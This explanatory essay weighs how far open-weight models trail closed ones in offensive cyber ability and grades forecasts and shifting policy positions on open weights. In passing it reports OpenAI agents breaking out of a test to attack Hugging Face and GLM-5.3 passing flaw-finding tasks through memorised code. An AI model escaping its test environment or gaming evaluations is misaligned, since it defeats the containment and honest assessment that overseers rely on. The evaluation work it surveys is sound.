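One test is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. The other test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and taking it over involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

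| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the 70 tasks | Closest closed model on the network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. V4 Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag there was more than seven months.

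America's CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It found the model's cyber skills about equal to those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. That lag is shorter than the one CAISI found for overall ability.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their ability slightly. It is less confident in the network result than in the short-task results because it has only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls partway through a network, the test cannot show whether the model lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. Only eight of the short tasks are at expert level, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of a model's expert score.

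A lag in months also leaves out price. One full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, so the extra attempts would help, provided V4 Pro has some chance of getting through.

AISI warned that its figure is "not predictive" of whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The warning is sensible because the lag shows how long open-weight developers took to match February's closed models. Using it to predict when they will match the April models assumes that the next step is about as hard as the last, but AISI called the April jumps some of the largest it had seen. The lag also grows by a month every month until somebody releases a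 better open-weight model, and then falls all at once.

### Forecasts of an open-weight Mythos

In the week of the announcement, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, described a delay of 6 to 18 months before somebody reproduces a closed lab's ability in the open. The figure, from Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, was for AI in general. He was unsure how far it applied to cybersecurity, since he expected open-weight models to stay closer to the frontier in coding. He also expected size to be an obstacle, and roughly guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 specialised chips, at around $10,000 a day.

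Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months was about any rival, open or closed. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected "many other companies" to develop models of the same class in that time. SC Media does not say when or where Anthropic gave the figure. In its 7 April announcement, which Lambert (2026) quoted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Anthropic gave no number and said only that "it will not be long" before such abilities spread.

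In June, AISI official Andrew Strait said that open models might be only five to seven months behind closed ones and warned that they would match Mythos within months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

| Who and when | Months | Models covered | Due, counting from 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, April | 6 to 18 | Open-weight, general ability | October 2026 to October 2027 |
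| Anthropic, as reported by SC Media | 6 to 12 | Any rival | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Strait, June | 5 to 7 | Open-weight, cyber | September to November 2026 |
| AISI, July | 4 to 7, not offered as a forecast | Open-weight, cyber | August to November 2026 |

Two security executives gave SC Media opposite views that summer. Srinivas Mukkamala of Securin said that a frontier ability becomes open-weight "in a few weeks", which was already wrong for Mythos Preview, then more than two months old. Drew Dennison of Semgrep said, correctly at the time, that GLM-5.2 was good at detecting flaws but that nothing open-weight was close to Mythos at writing exploits.

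### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the most capable US models. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished once in ten attempts. In AISI's first assessment of Mythos Preview, in April, that model averaged 22 steps and finished three times, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

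The number of finishes is weak evidence that the models differ. If the two were equally good and finished four times between them, Mythos Preview would get at least three of those finishes about 29% of the time. The average number of steps is better evidence. K3's 17 is close to the 16 that AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, which came out five months before K3.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working exploits. Models earn partial credit for the stages along the way, and a full exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. Anthropic's results in the table come from ten tries at each flaw, or 410 attempts.

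| Model, 2026 | Score with partial credit | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Not listed | 56 of 410 (Anthropic's test) |
| GLM-5.2, June | 24% | None |
| Kimi K3, July | 32% | 0 of 41 |
| Leading US models, July | 76% | 20 of 41 on average |
| GLM-5.3, August | 54% (Z.AI's own figure) | 50 of 410 (Anthropic's test) |

K3 did much better on general tests than on cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason. A US official accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, and those answers would teach little about hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. This explanation is a guess based on an allegation. If it is right, the cyber lag depends partly on what a developer can copy, and it could shrink quickly once a developer trains for hacking directly.

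GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap. Z.AI announced it on 14 August, three weeks after the K3 results, and published the weights about two weeks later. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the company's own scores, including 78% on ExploitBench for Mythos 5, Anthropic's later model, so GLM-5.3 was well behind the best closed models of August.

GLM-5.3 came close to April's Mythos Preview on an Anthropic test. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the two models produced 50 and 56 full exploits. The difference is 1.5 percentage points and the margin of error is at least 4.6 points, so the test does not show which model is better. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4%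 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and wants mandatory testing of capable open models, so it gains from a finding that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. But others who tested or studied the model broadly agree with Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems, which also points to April. Lambert, who thinks the fears about open weights are exaggerated, wrote that the model crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures".

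Lambert's claim is too strong. Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). ExploitBench uses public flaws, so memory may have raised GLM-5.3's score there, though it could have helped Mythos Preview too.

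### Grading the forecasts of capability

If full exploits are the standard, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview in late August 2026, just under five months after the announcement. Strait's forecast was the most accurate, since his forecast period began about ten days later. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months would also have been right, although AISI had good reason not to present it as a forecast.

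Counted from the announcement of Mythos, Lambert's period began on 7 October, so the match came nearly six weeks too early for him. But he counted from when a closed lab has an ability, and Anthropic must have had the model before announcing it. If Anthropic had it by the end of February, the delay was six months and Lambert was only just right. His worry about size was further off. He guessed that Mythos had 25 times as many parameters as GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the DeepLearning.AI newsletter.

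Anthropic's forecast runs until April 2027. SC Media reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in the summer, so at least two rivals have built models of roughly that class. It is unclear whether two companies count as "many". The forecast is on course if "within six to 12 months" is only a deadline, but if it also means that no rival would succeed before October, the first ones arrived early.

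These grades depend on the test. If the standard is taking over a whole network as often as Mythos Preview did, the public results don't show that an open-weight model has matched it, and Strait's forecast is unproven. The name "Mythos" also covers more than one version, so an open-weight model could match April's version and still trail May's. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May.

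Meanwhile, the best closed models have moved far ahead. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

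The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no human defenders were watching and that a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how the gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same. Open-weight models may therefore gain a great deal at once when they catch up.

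### Forecasts of harm

Some people forecast harm as well as capability. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", and Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Lambert collected these quotations in his October essay to check whether he had been fair to the people he was criticising.

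A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, though he conceded that hacking might be a red line for open releases. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of change. He called the harm forecast falsifiable and expected it to fail.

"Black October" then brought a rush of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, which many programmers use to store code. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, also had a major security incident. Lambert wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he should have defined "fine".

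A surge in newly announced security flaws could mean that attackers are using AI to find them, or that defenders are finding and repairing them first. Lambert took reports of overstretched security staff as a sign that the system was working, but the same reports would also fit a forecast of chaos.

Lambert is right that people can test the harm forecast in principle, but nobody stated it precisely enough, since "disaster" and "severe" have no figure or date attached. His own claim about April depends on a Mythos leak that did not happen, so a bet on it is void in de Finetti's terms. Quiet weeks in September cannot show what would have happened after such a leak, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 arrived.

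Finding a software flaw is also not enough to carry out an attack. Lambert describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could exploit a flaw in Firefox to copy files from visitors' computers. A criminal would still have to get victims to the site before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

But the cost of writing exploits has fallen sharply. Kumari reports that Anthropic used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, to combine two publicly known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40. It matters because many people are slow to install updates, so attackers can still use a flaw after its fix is public.

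### Criminal and defensive use

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic has reported that criminals used models to write malware and steal passwords. OpenAI disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT. Google described criminals preparing a mass attack with an exploit that AI had probably helped develop.

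These cases cannot show that criminals prefer closed models, because nobody can monitor how people use a downloaded open-weight model. If criminals switched to open-weight models, the companies' reports would probably look better. RUSI therefore wants British police and policymakers to prepare before criminals use these models routinely.

Recent attacks do not show how far open models trail closed ones either. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions lost some online services for days. Neither outlet names the models the attackers used.

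The evidence for defensive use is more specific. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j said Hugging Face turned to open models because it had no access to closed ones that were capable enough. This was the best-known AI attack of the year, and it is a good example for supporters of open models because an open-weight model helped to stop an attack by closed ones. But it is one case, and the attackers were not criminals.

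Semgrep's tests also suggest that open-weight models are useful to ordinary security teams. Semgrep asked models to find a common flaw that lets users see other users' data, and graded them on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and cost about $0.17 per flaw found, while the best Claude model running in Anthropic's coding tool scored 37%. GPT-5.5 scored 61% when directed by Semgrep's own software. Semgrep cautioned that it had run the test once, on one set of data. The software that directs a model may therefore matter more than a few months' difference between models, and attackers can write such software too.

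### Saxe's prediction for 2026

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, published *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* shortly after GLM-5.2 came out in June. He argued that closed models had been risky for attackers because developers kept records of every request, but that attackers could now train GLM-5.2 to accept any request and run it privately on eight high-end chips. He expected them to automate their work as programmers had done with coding agents in late 2025, and wrote that this was "likely to come this year".

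The prediction has a deadline of 31 December 2026 but no clear test. If one campaign run largely by AI is enough, the prediction had already come true when Saxe made it, because he cites an earlier Anthropic report on such a campaign, which used Claude. If it requires many criminal groups to work this way, there is no published count to test it against. The attacks on governments late in the year suggest he was right about the direction, but they do not show that attackers switched to open-weight models to avoid being watched, which was his main reason for expecting the change.

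Saxe's forecast of harm is close to that of people who want governments to restrict open weights, but he reached nearly the opposite policy conclusion. He thought it was too late to keep such tools from attackers, and he wanted defenders to get the best closed models quickly, even if some attackers got them too.

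## How both sides' claims changed between 2019 and 2026

In October 2026 Nathan Lambert reviewed his own forecast and admitted that he should have defined "fine". Most people in the dispute have revised their claims since 2019 without reviewing the old ones like this. Some had good reasons to change their minds, while others may have been avoiding admitting they were wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the philosopher Imre Lakatos offer ways to tell the difference.

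### How to judge a changed claim

From the 1980s to 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When a forecast failed, few experts concluded that they had misunderstood the subject. Tetlock listed seven defences they used instead. The invented examples below show how each might sound in the dispute over open weights.

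| Defence | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The condition was not met | "I said it would happen without safeguards, and developers added safeguards" |
| An outside shock intervened | "Chip controls stopped the model I had in mind" |
| It nearly happened | "The police caught one group just in time" |
| Right, but early | "Models will be that dangerous, only two years later than I said" |
| Nobody can predict such things | "AI moves too fast for forecasts" |
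| It was the better mistake | "I would rather warn too soon than too late" |
| The unlikely outcome occurred | "I said the chance was small, and small chances sometimes come up" |

Any of these defences can be true. De Finetti's called-off bet is a respectable version of "the condition was not met". Tetlock complained that experts used the defences selectively. Those who had been wrong said events had nearly gone their way, but those who had been right seldom said they had nearly been wrong.

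In 1970, Lakatos focused on the revised claim instead of the excuse. He thought scientists were entitled to protect a theory's central idea by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the change led to new predictions. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Lakatos called such a revision progressive, and called a revision degenerating if it only explained the failure away and made the theory harder to refute.

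Tetlock and Lakatos suggest two questions about any shift in position, although political positions are not scientific theories and a company may change a policy for reasons unrelated to evidence. The first is whether the speaker named the evidence that caused the shift, and the second is whether the new claim is easier to test than the old one. Both questions apply only if the same person or organisation made the two claims.

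### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish its weights. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version, called the decision "an experiment", and said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same model, but withheld the weights to give people time to discuss the consequences.

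Critics objected at once. In a commentary that month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but complained that the company had hinted at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for release but acknowledged having no final answer.

OpenAI then published larger versions in stages, with time between them to study each one.

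| 2019 | Largest version released | Evidence that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | None measured, only a list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2. In one survey group, 72% found selected samples credible, against 83% for New York Times articles |
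| November | 1.5 billion | Readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version |

In August, OpenAI also said it might not release the full model if one of its research partners found something worrying or if people misused the version it had just published. Hardly anyone else in this dispute has said in advance what would change a decision. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

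OpenAI named its evidence, but its position was less testable because it never specified how bad a partner's finding would have to be to stop the release. One partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. OpenAI also justified the last step of the release by the new model's small gain in credibility over the August version. The gain over the May version, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large. The same problem of changing baselines later arose with gpt-oss.

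Supporters of open weights often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the scares over GPT-2 and GPT-4 "came and went". Many people, he wrote, had expected misinformation to become a red line somewhere between the two models, but it had "different bottlenecks". He is right that the feared flood of misinformation did not follow. But GPT-2's developers presented the delayed release as a trial run for more powerful models, and they gave no probability or date, so their warning can hardly be proved wrong. Their best defence is that the delay was "the better mistake", since nine months did researchers fairly little harm.

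### OpenAI's reversals

OpenAI has since argued on both sides.

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | OpenAI was wrong to have favoured open release |
| May 2023 | OpenAI's leaders | An international authority should oversee work above a capability or computing threshold |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposes California's SB 1047, a safety bill for large models |
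| January 2025 | Sam Altman, chief executive | OpenAI has been on the wrong side of history over open models |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Releases gpt-oss |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Signs the industry letter in favour of open weights |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Wants mandatory national safety rules based on capability |

Sutskever's statement is the most useful for scoring. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he told The Verge, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, publishing it made no sense, and he predicted that within "a few years" this would be "completely obvious to everyone". His argument depended on future models. A month later, in a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said that capability at the time was "not that high". He had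 also admitted to The Verge that competition was then a stronger reason for secrecy than safety.

Sutskever's forecast about opinion has failed so far. By August 2026, 235 companies, including OpenAI, had signed the industry letter (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A defender could say the forecast was right but early, because "a few years" might mean five. Sutskever has not obviously changed his view. He left OpenAI in 2024, and in July 2026 he signed a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to pace frontier AI deliberately (Willison 2026).

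In May 2023, Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. Their proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, would have exempted open-source projects below a significant threshold. In March 2024, a study for the US State Department by the consultancy Gladstone AI went further, urging officials to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights.

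Altman reversed Sutskever's verdict in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His short reply to a question on Reddit cited no safety evidence, so the obvious explanation is competition. OpenAI did gather safety evidence before it released gpt-oss that August, by testing versions of the model modified for harmful use.

OpenAI explained its 2026 shift better. In September its head of global affairs endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) and wrote that OpenAI had not supported some of them before. He attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". Readers can check this reason against test results, though he did not say which results would have been enough to justify it.

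### Has Anthropic been consistent?

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the 2019 post about GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic. In July 2026 Dario Amodei wrote for Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He also claimed to have consistently advocated for controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models.

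The claim about testing holds up. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Amodei asked that powerful new models pass safety tests before release. In August 2024 he gave cautious support to SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans and accept some liability for catastrophes. He thought the burdens of some provisions were likely to be manageable if officials acted judiciously, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Opponents, including Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected to the bill's thresholds and liability rules. Critics also warned that it would harm the open-source community, although it did not ban open weights. The governor vetoed the bill.

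His support for chip controls also goes back years, but his support for a crackdown on distillation looks newer. In a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek, he argued for export controls and took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled US models.

Whether it is true that Anthropic's CEO never sought a ban depends on what counts as a ban. Near the end of his July post, he makes the narrower claim that Anthropic is not advocating a ban on open-weight models "as a category". In June he had written that the government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic has also proposed a regulator, modelled on the US aviation authority, that would screen advanced models before release.

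If such a regulator tested two equally capable models, one closed and one open-weight, the closed model might pass because of its developer's safeguards, while the open-weight model might fail because, as Amodei writes, guardrails are very hard to apply to it. A rule that formally treats both alike could therefore stop most open releases above some level of capability. Amodei answers that testing should settle whether open models carry more risk, and that researchers may find ways to make them safer. That is fair, but people who accuse him of wanting a ban may be describing the same policy as people who deny it.

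An unnamed source close to the administration said that leading AI labs or their allies had brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The source did not name Anthropic in the quoted remarks. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Neither remark shows that Amodei's statement is false, and his public record doesn't show what anybody said in private.

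In June 2026 the White House flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Export controls then forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, points out that Anthropic argued much the same case then as the industry letter's signatories did a month later. A company can support the government's power to block models and still object to one use of it, but the episode suggests that developers will contest test results when the tests are mandatory.

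Critics have documented clearer reversals in other areas. A list that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. These reversals concern how the company treats its own models, so they are not evidence for or against what Amodei says about open weights.

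The harm Amodei fears has changed much more than the remedy he proposes. In 2019 he and his co-authors worried about fake text, in 2023 he warned of biological weapons, and by 2026 he had added cyberattacks. In Lakatos's terms, the central idea would be that some models are too dangerous to release without controls, and the particular harm would be a surrounding assumption. Lakatos would call it degenerating to move to a new harm whenever the old one failed to appear. But Amodei did not abandon the biological warning, and the warning about cyberattacks came with tests that outsiders could repeat, such as counts of working exploits. His 2026 position is weak because it depends on the phrase "sufficiently capable". He says that testing should decide, which is progress, but he gives no result that would count as a fail.

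### Meta from 2023 to 2026

Meta has been the best-known American supporter of open weights, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has spoken for it throughout.

| Date | Zuckerberg's or Meta's position |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Told at a closed Senate forum that Llama 2 could give instructions for making anthrax, Zuckerberg replies that people can find them on the internet, according to press accounts |
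| April 2024 | In a podcast interview, he says Meta would stop releasing models openly if a change in their abilities made it irresponsible |
| July 2024 | In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argues that open models are safer, and that the test should be whether a model enables more harm than a search engine |
| February 2025 | In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promises to hold back models that would help significantly towards a catastrophic attack, until it has reduced the risk |
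| July 2025 | In a letter on "personal superintelligence", he writes that Meta must be careful about what it releases openly |
| July 2026 | Meta signs the industry letter |

The argument that models give people little help beyond what the internet already provides was good by Lakatos's standard, because anyone can test it by giving one group a model and another a search engine. RAND's and OpenAI's small trials of early 2024 found little or no effect, but later tests with trained biologists found large gains on written tasks. People who made the argument in 2023 would need to revise it if they meant all models rather than only Llama 2.

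Meta's 2025 framework was more specific than anything Zuckerberg had said before, but it was not a reversal, because he had left himself room to change course in April 2024. In it, Meta named the outcomes it feared, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company and help for low-skilled people in making known biological weapons. Meta said it would stop development of a model at the "critical" risk level and withhold release at the "high" level. That made its position easier to refute, since an outsider could in principle show that a released model met the description. However, Meta declined to attach test scores to the levels because it did not think evaluations were reliable enough.

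The July 2025 letter was harder to test because being "careful" about open-sourcing models does not rule out any particular release. Zuckerberg cited the new safety concerns that superintelligence would raise, not any finding about an existing model. He may have been allowing for future risks, but the motive may also have been commercial. In the 2024 essay he had written that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost the company little. A company that wants to charge for its best model has a reason to keep it closed, however dangerous it is.

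### Lambert's red line

Lambert conceded in April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, that cyber abuse might be "a red line" that makes releasing text models above some capability "morally grey". He also thought image models were well past their own first red line, because people already used open-weight ones to make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

He gave his reason. The danger people saw in GPT-4, especially in biology, had seemed hypothetical to him, but software plainly is open to attack. He also listed what he wanted researchers to measure:

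- whether open-weight models keep pace with closed ones in cybersecurity specifically, and not just in coding
- what effect Mythos and Project Glasswing have on existing security problems, as judged by somebody other than Anthropic
- if open-weight models do keep pace and Mythos proves weak for defence, how to monitor, or if necessary regulate, those particular abilities

This is the most progressive revision on the openness side. It replaces a general doubt about scares with two conditions that researchers can investigate, and connects them to a possible policy change. AISI's tests and GLM-5.3's results have since answered much of the question about pace, but no independent party has settled the question about defence.

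Lambert still did not say how capable a model must be to cross the line, and a developer cannot tell from "morally grey" whether to publish. He kept his central claim that a general ban would be a mistake because some other country would then become the centre of open-model development. Lakatos would allow that, since the revision makes the surrounding claims more exact. When Lambert reviewed his position that October, he said he was nervous about it instead of using one of the defences Tetlock describes.

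### The proposed limits on Chinese models

The industry letter of July 2026 was mostly a response to plans in Washington. Officials had considered four measures against Chinese open-weight models in 2025, according to Axios' account of the secret battle:

| Proposal | Who considered it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put several Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Commerce Department | Cuts off US access unless the government grants a licence |
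| Issue a security advisory on Chinese labs | National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | Discourages companies without forbidding anything |
| Make US firms that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches | White House | Makes hosting too risky for many firms |
| Use powers over domestic supply chains | Commerce Department | Targets Chinese open-source models through draft rules |

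Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked all four. Some of them had left the government by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* attributes the alarm among national security officials to K3's advanced coding skill, open weights, low cost and lack of guardrails. By 20 July, people close to the discussions said a ban had gained new momentum.

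The letter appeared four days later. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration was by then defending open weights while accusing Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for companies that covertly distilled models.

The measures that followed were narrower. In August, the White House's framework for reviewing new models specified that it did not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). On 19 October, the Homeland Security Department ordered civilian federal agencies to remove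 DeepSeek products because using them might send sensitive data to China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

Most of this has little to do with the predictions about weapons. Officials cited trade, data security and intellectual property, so their decisions can't confirm or refute a claim that models above some threshold are too dangerous to publish.

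### What the signatories conceded

The letter, which Microsoft coordinated, acknowledges that open weights "carry real and distinct risks". This refers only to the loss of control after release, which nobody disputed in 2023, so it is not a large change from the argument that models add little to what is already on the internet. The signatories do not mention biological weapons, and they cite no test result or incident as having changed their minds.

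Only some signatories have a record to compare with the letter. Meta used to argue that a model adds little to a search engine, and now argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Zuckerberg had already made a version of the newer claim in 2024, so this is more a change of emphasis than a new idea. The newer claim is also harder to test. A trial can compare a model with a search engine in a few weeks, whereas comparing attackers' gains with defenders' gains means measuring both across a whole economy. By Lakatos's standard, Meta's case has become harder to refute, even though its wording is more candid.

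The letter also warns against "premature restrictions", which implies that restrictions might be justified later, but the signatories don't say how to tell when. They are clearer that they would not accept rules based on forecasts alone, because they ask for protections tied to demonstrated harms. Amodei, by contrast, would have a model tested before anybody could demonstrate harm.

One of the signatories' predictions may soon be tested. They warn that restrictions would drive innovation overseas, and Lambert likewise expects another country to take the lead if the United States stops. In October 2026, however, China proposed its own export controls. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft covers core technologies of models that meet certain technical thresholds, including training with 10²⁶ operations, two trillion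 parameters or a place in the world's top ten. China's commerce ministry described the controls as limited in scope, and they would not cover access through apps and online services. If the final rules stop Chinese developers from publishing their best weights, the claim that somebody else will always release such weights becomes much weaker.

OpenAI has tried to hold both positions. Lehane wants mandatory rules based on capability, and he reaffirmed OpenAI's signature on the letter in the same post. He says safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and argues that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier. He also expects open models to approach today's frontier, but does not explain what should happen to an open-weight model that gets there and fails the tests.

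## How much credit a prediction of "not yet" deserves

Supporters of open weights have answered most warnings since 2023 by saying that the danger has not arrived. They have been right so far about mass-casualty attacks, since no large-scale biological attack carried out with a model's help is publicly known. The value of this record depends on what other people were forecasting for the same months, because a prediction that everyone shares doesn't show who understands the subject better.

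### Scoring two forecasters quarter by quarter

In an invented example, a sceptic gives a 2% chance each quarter to a serious attack carried out with an open-weight model's help, and a worried forecaster gives 15%. The logarithmic score, on which lower is better, grades them like this:

| What happens in the quarter | Sceptic (2%) | Worried forecaster (15%) | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.16 | Sceptic, by 0.14 |
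| A serious attack | 3.91 | 1.90 | Worried forecaster, by 2.01 |

The sceptic gains a little in each quiet quarter and loses a lot when the attack comes. They stay ahead only if at least 15 quiet quarters, or nearly four years, come before the attack. Under the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes less, 11 are enough.

The gap between two logarithmic scores also measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecaster over the other. A quiet quarter is 0.98 / 0.85, or about 1.15, times as probable on the sceptic's view as on the worried forecaster's. The logarithm of this likelihood ratio is 0.14, the gap between their scores. Over 15 quiet quarters the ratios multiply to about 8.5. If the worried forecaster were right, a run that long would still happen about 9% of the time.

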